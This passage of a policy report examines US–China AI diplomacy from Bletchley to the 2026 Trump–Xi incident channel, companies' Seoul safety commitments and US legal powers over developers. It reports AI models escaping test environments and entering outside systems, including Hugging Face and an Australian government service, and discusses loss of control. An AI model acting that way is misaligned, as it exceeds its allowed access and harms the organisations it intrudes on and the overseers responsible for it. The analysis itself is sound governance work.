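| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Recognition of "industry-led voluntary measures" |

Only the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations have both countries' support, and neither commits anyone to letting an outsider test a model. The New Delhi text, reproduced in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), is largely about spreading the benefits of AI. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions frontier models or the danger of losing control of them. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

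Some of this pattern comes from who was invited and from changes of government rather than from a deliberate refusal to regulate companies. But in more than two years of summits, the United States and China never both signed a text that went further than the Bletchley Declaration on what developers should do.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

Companies made the most specific promises. At Seoul, sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The only Chinese company was Zhipu, a start-up that sells language models mainly to businesses. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the organisers had approached other Chinese developers. It cautions against reading their absence as a lack of interest and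 notes that Chinese firms later made safety commitments of their own. In February 2025 two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, signed the Seoul commitments, as did the American firms Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025). The twenty signatories then included eleven American and three Chinese companies, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable, explain how it would keep risks below them, and state what it would do if it could not. A company might decide, for instance, that a model able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen is intolerable unless its safeguards withstand months of expert attack. It would test each new model for that ability before release. The company had promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at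 all" if the safeguards failed and it could not repair them.

This is much closer to a clear commitment than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but each company sets its own thresholds and may later change its approach if it announces the change and gives reasons. Under one overlooked clause, the thresholds should align with international agreements that the company's home government has joined. An agreement between Washington and Beijing on a specific danger could therefore shape a company's framework without any new law, if the company honoured the clause. The declarations both governments have signed contain no thresholds.

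### How well the companies kept their promises

By the February 2025 deadline, most of the original companies had not done everything they promised. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, names Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. More frameworks appeared later, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, counts twelve companies with published policies, none of them Chinese. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures among the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies.

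Chinese companies may still be careful in practice. In September 2026 the newsletter AI Safety in China reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. A company can take such a precaution without a framework, but outsiders then have no earlier promise to compare it with.

Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the commitments to keep. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. The scores were low, which may be unsurprising in a field this young. More damagingly, the paper found that the wording is often too vague for a reader to predict what a company will decide, or to determine afterwards whether it kept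 its word.

The promise to stop has fared worst. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a panel of reviewers graded nine companies, gave its highest overall grade to Anthropic. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that this grade was a C+ and that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts". If a company can rewrite its limits as its models approach them, the promise offers little protection in the one situation where it would be hard to keep, although companies could reply that the Seoul text allows them to revise their approach.

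The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, and its grades depend on the criteria it chooses, so a C+ should not carry too much weight. It is easier to check whether a company has removed a pause commitment from its policy.

### How a declaration can work without penalties

The Bletchley Declaration carries no penalties, so it affects developers only if other people use it. Diplomats can reuse its wording, scientists can write the assessment it calls for, officials can build institutions to pursue its aims, and critics can hold companies to what they said. Each of these has happened to some extent since Bletchley.

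Shared vocabulary is the most modest of these effects. Once governments have agreed on a name for a danger, their officials can discuss it without first arguing over whether it exists, and can write it into domestic rules. The companies at Seoul took their definition of frontier AI almost word for word from the Bletchley Declaration, and in September 2026 AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks. It would be hard to prove that Bletchley caused this, since Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, had co-signed a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI a week before the summit. The vocabulary can also fall out of use, as it did in the New Delhi text.

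The joint scientific assessment has lasted better. At Bletchley every country present, including China, welcomed a plan for a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, led the writing, advised by a panel that included representatives of the participating countries. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, and the series became the International AI Safety Report. The idea is that governments that help produce an account of the evidence will find it harder to dispute the facts later, so negotiators can focus on what to do. Agreement among scientists played this role before the Montreal Protocol on ozone.

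The latest full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in February 2026, after the United States had rejected the Paris statement the year before. Scientists from both countries also sit on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which covers priorities for safety research. The committee includes Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, all serving as individuals. But a company can agree with an assessment and still release the model. An update from November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), notes that many of the measures in companies' frameworks are voluntary. It also cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies did best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on protecting model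 weights from theft.

The new testing institutes had the most direct effect on what governments can know. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit, and Japan, South Korea and Canada had followed by the Seoul summit. Before then, to find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, a minister mostly had to ask the company that made it. An institute can employ its own specialists and, if the developer allows it, run its own tests. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, but by April 2024 three of them had yet to give the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

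China's signature also contributed little to the creation of these institutes. They grew out of the second-day testing statement and the Seoul leaders' texts, neither of which China signed. Britain would almost certainly have opened its institute even if China had not attended Bletchley.

Companies that break public promises risk embarrassment, and those promises sometimes later become law. Before the Bletchley summit, Britain asked the leading developers for their safety policies, and seven of them, including OpenAI and Meta, published responses. At the Seoul summit, governments got companies to make a common promise with a deadline, which gave watchdogs a standard to measure them against. Legislators could then write the companies' voluntary safety frameworks into law. Stelling and colleagues observe that new laws increasingly refer to the frameworks and build them into reporting requirements.

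The Seoul summit's effect varied by company. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, explains that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks before the summit and that the Seoul commitments drew on them. The better evidence of the summit's effect is that more than half of the twelve frameworks appeared in 2025, the year of the Seoul deadline. Companies such as G42 in Abu Dhabi and Naver in South Korea might well not have written one without it.

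However, embarrassment has not prevented the retreat from pause commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, five large American developers published fuller frameworks in 2026 as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Legal pressure may also matter in China, where the institute's earlier *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that domestic rules gave companies a stronger baseline on some indicators. Voluntary promises seem to have supplied a template, and the prospect of enforcement gave companies a stronger reason to follow it.

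### The five links

Unlike the Lima promise, the Bletchley Declaration concerns products that private companies design, own and sell. All five links therefore have to hold, and the declaration's text establishes none of them.

The commitment is too loose for an outsider to identify a violation. The declaration contains no power to compel, so a developer that ignores it risks only criticism. Any legal authority over developers has to come from each country's existing or future laws. The British chair's summary records the view of several participants that voluntary commitments would need "a legal or regulatory footing in due course". Countries that founded institutes learned more, but their officials still relied on companies' consent.

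The declaration does not address weights already released, and the governments did not agree on them. The chair's summary mentions a debate about whether open models endanger safety or help it. Bill Drexel of the think tank CNAS told TIME that Wu used his opening speech to defend open release (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). Drexel pointed out that the practice benefits China and that some in the West were moving away from it. The US and China therefore signed a text about frontier safety while apparently disagreeing about one of the main ways frontier models spread.

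### Breakthrough or empty gesture

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, considered China's signature a vindication. Some people had said that he shouldn't invite China, and others that China would never agree to anything. "Both were wrong," Sunak told reporters. The invitation had been a political risk, since his predecessor Liz Truss publicly opposed it. Jeffrey Ding, a specialist on Chinese technology at George Washington University, also thought it important to include China, as one of the two main developers of frontier models.

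Drexel thought that anyone who saw the two powers "coming together on AI" had missed the larger picture. Two weeks before the summit, Washington had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Drexel read Wu's remark that all nations have the right to develop AI as a reply to those restrictions. Drexel also suggested that talking about safety might simply buy China time to catch up, and reported that American diplomats find China tends to put its rivalry with the United States ahead of common problems such as climate change.

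Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, answered that rivals can cooperate on something specific without having good relations. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, during the Cold War. This is a fair reply to the claim that rivalry rules out any useful agreement, but the Bletchley Declaration is weaker than the treaty, which contains legal obligations and requires states without nuclear weapons to accept international inspection of their nuclear material.

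Downs and colleagues judge an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. By that test, signing the Bletchley Declaration required almost nothing of China or the United States. Neither government had to pass a law, inspect a company or delay a model. Later events suggest that the declaration was not the start of a deeper commitment. China stayed out of the Seoul ministers' more specific plan to define severe risk, and the United States turned down even the broad principles of Paris.

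China's presence did have some value. It put a Chinese minister on record, beside an American one, accepting that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, at a time when such concerns were less common in China than in the West. It also brought China into the scientific assessment from the beginning. Both would make a later agreement easier to draft. But the signature changed very little for developers. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai signed a separate, more demanding promise, and two years after Bletchley none of them had published the framework it called for.

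## The 2026 Trump–Xi dialogue and its AI incident channel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. By the end of September their governments had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up an incident channel for warning each other when something goes badly wrong. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the agreement contains no requests to companies. But the models that might cause such a problem mostly belong to companies, so a government usually has to hear about it from a company before it can warn the other government.

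### Three summits

By early 2026 the US and Chinese governments had held no official dialogue on AI safety since the Geneva talks of May 2024, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software weaknesses and that it would not release the model publicly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026), a Brookings commentary, calls the announcement the turning point in the movement to restart the talks. Anthropic's programme to help selected organisations protect their systems included no Chinese institutions, and its chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access.

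Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. American media reported that the AI agenda covered unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, though The Wire China notes that neither government had confirmed this. Trump said afterwards that the leaders had discussed AI guardrails, but they signed no text on them (The Next Web). On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

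The two sides described its purpose differently. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of a "protocol" on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Guo spoke of promoting AI development and improving its governance for the benefit of the world. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts of the wider summit and concluded that it had produced "a mutually useful ambiguity".

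The American proposal became more specific on 20 September, when Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent suggested that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty. The Chinese state news agency's report, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI and did not mention the proposal.

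Within a week China had accepted the idea, at least in outline. Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published what they had agreed. The Chinese version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh, between drug enforcement and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta. It contains three commitments:

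- an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits"
- a further exchange in November 2026
- a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents"

The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains the same three commitments, except that the next exchange was to happen "by" November. It also refers to "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, a term the White House said both leaders had agreed to use. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and doesn't mention this agreement.

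Trump seems to use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, since he objects that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. An "SI incident" is therefore probably any AI incident. But many specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. Without a shared definition, a government that wanted to keep quiet about an accident could claim that the model involved fell short of that level.

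Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's longer Korean-language report (2026) adds that Trump called for more cooperation on agriculture, energy and super intelligence. It uses this last term, the American one, only when reporting Trump's remarks. Neither account describes any progress on the incident channel.

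It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Korea Times had written that the November deadline appeared to refer to the leaders' meeting. If so, the exchange may have been a few minutes of a conversation that also covered trade, Taiwan and fentanyl. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami.

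### What the channel is for

Bessent has described the channel as a direct way for either government to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. He said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Suppose an American company is testing a model that can break into computer systems, and the model gets out of its test environment and into the network of a Chinese hospital group. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to servers in Virginia. They may reasonably suspect an American intelligence agency, and their government may consider retaliating. Washington could promptly tell Beijing that a company's test had gone wrong, that the company was shutting the model down, and which addresses the hospital group should block.

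Beijing might not believe the message, since a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Washington would be more convincing if it could supply details investigators could check, such as when the model connected and which files it opened. The developer would hold most of those records.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone." But as EconoTimes notes, the two governments have not publicly said who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

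The choice of staff would affect what the channel could do. Bessent and He, who negotiated it, also run the trade talks, and neither would be the obvious person to interpret a server log during an incident. Technical specialists could interpret the log but could not promise that their government would hold back from retaliating. The Geneva talks had a similar problem. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards trade. An effective channel would need both technical specialists and political officials on each side, and they would need to know one another beforehand.

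American officials have described the threshold for an alert in two ways. The September proposal covered national security events. By November Bessent was speaking of serious incidents involving a country's own models, which could include an expensive accident that threatened no country's security. His wording also does not make clear which country an altered open-weight model belongs to. If criminals in a third country modify a Chinese model and use it to attack an American bank, the model could be considered China's because a Chinese company trained it, or it could be considered to belong to whoever is running it.

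EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. A government could then mistake a technical failure for an attack even if the line worked. A second line may soon exist, because the two armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an AI system interfered with a military network, the incident might be reported on either line.

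### A warning has to start with a developer

During the Cold War, the leaders on the hotline commanded the weapons they worried about. If a missile had gone off course, the armed forces that launched it would probably have known first. When an AI model misbehaves, the first to know is more likely to be an engineer at the company that trained it or an administrator at the organisation whose systems it has entered.

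Before a government can send a warning, the developer must notice the incident, understand that it is serious, and tell an official. That official must pass the report to whoever runs the channel, and someone senior must agree to share it with a rival. If a company takes twelve days to find the problem in its logs and five more to investigate and consult its lawyers, and officials then take three days to agree on a message, Beijing hears about the incident on the twentieth day, and it hardly matters whether the channel takes a minute or an hour to deliver the message.

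Faster reporting at home would therefore do more good than a faster line between the governments. A legal duty to report within, say, 24 hours would shorten the time between a company noticing an incident and its government learning of it. The duty would not help the company notice the incident sooner, and it would achieve little if officials could not judge how serious the incident was. Of the five links between a promise and a developer, the channel relies most on the government's knowledge of what developers do. It requires less power over developers than a promise to restrict releases, because they only have to provide information.

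Open-weight models make even this difficult, because developers cannot see what downstream users do with them. MacCarthy and Schonander note that China's models are almost all open, so the Chinese government could have full access to its developers' records and still know nothing about an incident involving a Chinese model in Brazil. American developers that sell access to closed models can see more of how those models are used. Even if both governments shared warnings honestly, most might therefore come from Washington, and American critics could easily mistake the imbalance for Chinese concealment.

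If companies are free to decide what they report, they may also tell Washington less about accidents when it might share the information with Beijing. A developer that reports an accident in confidence would prefer that the details not reach a foreign government and perhaps, through it, a competitor. The report might reveal what an unreleased model can do, or a weakness in the company's security that others could exploit. Officials could reduce the problem by promising to pass on only what the other side needs to protect itself.

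Governments have similar reasons to stay silent. Even a well-informed administration might withhold a warning to avoid exposing a useful capability or embarrassing a national champion. The published commitments include no penalty for withholding one, and the other government might never find out.

The channel could still be useful when the developer has noticed nothing. Victims can also report attacks, and a government can use the channel to ask a question instead of giving a warning. If American investigators found an unfamiliar AI agent in a power company's systems, they could ask Beijing whether a Chinese laboratory had lost control of it. Beijing would find it easier to ask its companies about a specific incident than to discover an unknown one, but it would still need them to answer truthfully.

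### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI research model entered the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The governments agreed on the channel in September, too late for it to have carried a warning, but the case helps show what the channel would do in a similar incident.

Whether the channel could have helped depends on when Washington learned of the intrusion. If OpenAI told officials as soon as it discovered the intrusion, they could have warned Beijing before the news became public. If officials learned of it from a public announcement, Beijing could have read the same announcement, and the channel would have added nothing. The AI commitments that the governments published in September don't mention any particular incident, so they don't help show which scenario is closer to the truth.

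Even well-informed officials might not have used the channel. An American company's model had entered another American company's systems, which most people would regard as a domestic matter. The incident would meet the "national security" threshold only if officials thought the model could do the same to more sensitive targets. It does fit the broader description of a serious incident involving a country's own models, which does not require the incident to affect the other country.

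China could still have had a legitimate interest, because Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish model weights on Hugging Face. An intruder able to alter those files could have distributed faulty or malicious versions to every later user. Washington would have had a good reason to warn Beijing if there was evidence of tampering, or if nobody could yet rule it out. Otherwise, a warning seems unlikely under any threshold that American officials have described.

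A second OpenAI incident raises the same difficulty. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. Here the model did cross a border and enter a government system, but Australia's government had the most urgent need to know, and a line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped it.

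Both incidents began inside a company and involved models under development. A rule requiring developers to test products before release, like the one in the earlier hypothetical pledge, might not have prevented either. A definition of "incident" that covered only models already on sale would also miss some of the most important cases.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also reached an understanding about AI in war. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three descriptions of the understanding from the interview, and they are not equivalent.

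The broadest version was that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". This would rule out a ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. Bessent then said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which would allow the defence system but apparently not a fully automated air campaign. Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general could comply with this version by ordering the campaign to begin and letting software choose every target after that.

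All three go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, "involved" is weaker than "control", because a junior officer who watches a screen and could in theory object counts as involved.

China does not appear to have confirmed the understanding. Neither of Xinhua's accounts of the meeting mentions military AI. Xi's remark that AI should always remain under human control is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is about AI in general, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's own position rather than something the two leaders agreed on. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint statement in Shenzhen that day (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). It promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI.

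This makes the evidence for the Shenzhen understanding much weaker than the evidence for the Lima statement, which both governments published in almost the same words. Bessent may have made a friendly exchange sound firmer than it was, or China may have agreed in the meeting and seen no need to announce it. The second explanation is plausible because China had stated in a white paper a year earlier that all relevant weapons systems should be under human control, so agreeing would have required little change in its position.

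If the understanding is real, each government could keep its own side, as with the Lima promise, but could not easily check what the other's software decides once an operation has begun.

### How cooperative the two governments are

The leaders get along well. Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump reassured Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but Trump's term ends in January 2029.

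The two governments disagree about global AI rules. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, though he accepted that AI had harmful elements that required careful management (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi had called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, welcomed the new dialogue in September but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

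The United States proposed the incident channel and has explained it in more detail than China, whose public commitment amounts to one sentence, even though China is the government that wants international rules. A channel for warnings restricts nobody's models, so it is one of the few forms of cooperation that an administration opposed to global rules can comfortably support. Domestic policy is a harder test for the administration, since Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If that reluctance extends to requiring companies to report accidents, the United States will have less information to share through the channel.

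The two countries have continued to compete over chips throughout the dialogue. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls were not part of the September talks, although China has consistently wanted to reopen the issue. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. In an interview after the summit, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He thus presented China as both a partner in managing AI incidents and a source of them.

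The channel still has some value. Rivals need a way to prevent misunderstandings more than friends do, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the September summit mainly for its working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating. The two governments have agreed to communicate, but not to slow down, share control or limit what their companies build.

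### How ambitious the talks should be

MacCarthy and Schonander think this is about as much as anyone should want for now. They would limit the dialogue to regular meetings where government technical experts compare methods for testing models and reducing risks. They suggest a short list of risks to discuss, made up of cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They would exclude export controls and Chinese access to American models. The dialogue would also cover how to make open models more secure, without pressing China to publish fewer of them.

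Above all, they want to avoid a negotiation. They borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment the idea of "parallel" action, in which neither side adopts a safety measure only because the other has. Their example is the Lima statement, where they think Biden and Xi negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but each side had its own reasons for following it.

This approach is attractive because nobody needs to detect cheating. If the United States tests models for help with biological weapons because it fears those weapons, it will continue whether or not China does the same. The drawback is that each government does only what it already wanted to do, which Downs and colleagues would call shallow cooperation. The talks could still help a government that wants to test models but lacks good methods, though they would do little about one that has the methods and prefers not to impose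 them on its companies.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, written for Carnegie before the Beijing summit, Singer (2026) also wants a narrow focus on extreme risks, beginning with how to test for them, and rejects any deal that would trade American chips for Chinese safety commitments. He is more hopeful than the record of the Geneva talks would suggest, because Chinese institutions have since taken extreme risks more seriously. For example, Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests, and an Anthropic co-founder found the results similar to his company's.

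Singer gives developers a larger role. He wants the US government to work closely with them, partly because they know the most about their models and partly to avoid revealing secrets by accident. He would share general methods for organising "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave, but not the specific prompts that extract dangerous information. Working closely with developers would make it easier to change what they do, since the people who hear about a better test could start using it the following week. It would also give companies influence over the standards governments may later use to judge them, a danger Singer acknowledges.

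Other specialists would go further. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place modest limits on American capabilities. They also cite the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who suggests a crisis-management mechanism with red lines on matters such as cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. McGuire's proposal would require both governments to restrain their developers, and each would want evidence that the other had done so. Triolo's would require less of them, but a red line on misuse by non-state actors would still apply to people whom neither government controls.

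The September agreement took up part of Triolo's idea by creating a channel for crises, but it set no red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander had allowed for something similar when they suggested that each side might commit to contacting the other between meetings if something urgent happened. But they also advised against aiming for shared norms. That advice suits comparing testing methods, which requires no agreement, but it doesn't suit the channel, because two governments cannot run an alert system well unless they agree on what deserves an alert.

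Such an agreement could be quite small. For example, each government might promise to notify the other within a day of learning that one of its developers had lost control of a model outside the developer's own network, if the model could reach systems in the other country. This would not require limits on training, inspections or concessions on chips. Each government would, however, have to make sure that its developers told it in time.

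## What Washington can require of American developers

The incident channel with China depends largely on developers reporting accidents to the US government. Officials can always ask for these reports, but their power to require them depends on American law, which Trump's meetings with Xi did not change.

### Why a president's promise does not bind a company

American presidents make commitments to other countries in three main forms. A political statement, such as the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, creates no legal obligation. An executive agreement can bind the United States under international law without a Senate vote. It rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a statute. A treaty, in the American constitutional sense, needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The September 2026 commitments on AI look like political statements, since each government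 simply published its own list.

Even a treaty may not be enforceable against a company in American courts. The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Houston police had arrested José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, for murder without telling him, as a treaty required, that he could contact his consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but Texas refused. The Supreme Court accepted that the United States had an obligation under international law, but decided by six votes to three that American courts could not enforce it, because neither the treaties involved nor any statute had made it domestic law. The Court also held that only Congress could make it domestic law, so Bush's memorandum did not bind Texas, which executed Medellín that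 August.

Suppose Trump and Xi signed an agreement that every frontier model must pass a government test before release, and an American developer released one that had not passed. If the Commerce Department wanted to fine the company, it would need a statute that allowed the fine, because the agreement with China would not give it that authority.

Presidents have sometimes had more success. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld an executive agreement that took American companies' claims against Iran out of US courts as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran. But the justices relied on emergency legislation and on Congress's long acceptance that presidents settle such claims. Presidents have no similar history of deciding which software a company may release. A closer precedent may be Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 to keep them running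 during the Korean War. The Court ruled against him because no statute authorised the seizure.

### Powers the government already has

Existing statutes do give the government some power over developers, though Congress wrote most of them for other purposes.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders before other customers' orders, and collect information about industries that matter to defence. In October 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. No court had ruled on whether the act authorised it, and critics thought Biden had wrongly used a law about production to regulate. A power to demand information would suit the incident channel well, but it is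 much harder to read the act as letting the president forbid a release.

Emergency powers and export controls mainly govern dealings with foreigners. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send chips, software or technical knowledge abroad. Washington could use these laws to stop a developer from selling a closed model to a Chinese company. They give it little power over how the developer tests the same model in California, and further legal limits on these powers apply when a developer wants to publish a model's weights.

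The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices and compel companies to hand over documents. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records on safety incidents and safeguards. This power makes voluntary promises slightly more binding, because a company that advertises a safety measure it does not use may be deceiving its customers. However, the FTC mostly acts after the conduct has occurred. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, and it cannot require a developer to get permission before a release.

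Criminal law has a similar weakness. Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, prosecutors are to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the main hacking statute covers intentional access. When a model escapes from a test and enters someone else's network, its developer may have been careless without intending the intrusion.

Procurement requirements affect only companies that want government business, and the agency buying from them may not want more safety. In its dispute with the Pentagon earlier in 2026, Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions on how the armed forces used its models.

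The government body with the most relevant expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI can study a model in depth if the developer provides access, and it can share its findings with other officials. It has no statutory power to demand access to a model or delay its release.

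### Voluntary testing and a "morally binding" accord

The White House has relied on developers' voluntary cooperation. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told several agencies to design a framework for testing advanced models before release. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners.

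Each part of the framework leaves developers room to do less. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer two days and still be within the framework. The threshold depends only on cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking might fall outside it. A company can also decline to take part. The order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, "preclearance" or permits for new models.

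These limits were a choice, since an earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Eight days after Trump signed the shorter version, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a stricter approach. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and systems that automate AI research. Axios also expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect its own position.

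Pressure on the administration grew over the summer as OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. On 29 September, Trump hosted technology executives for lunch and announced a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the Seoul commitments, did not sign. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to prevent their systems from hacking or otherwise entering other systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

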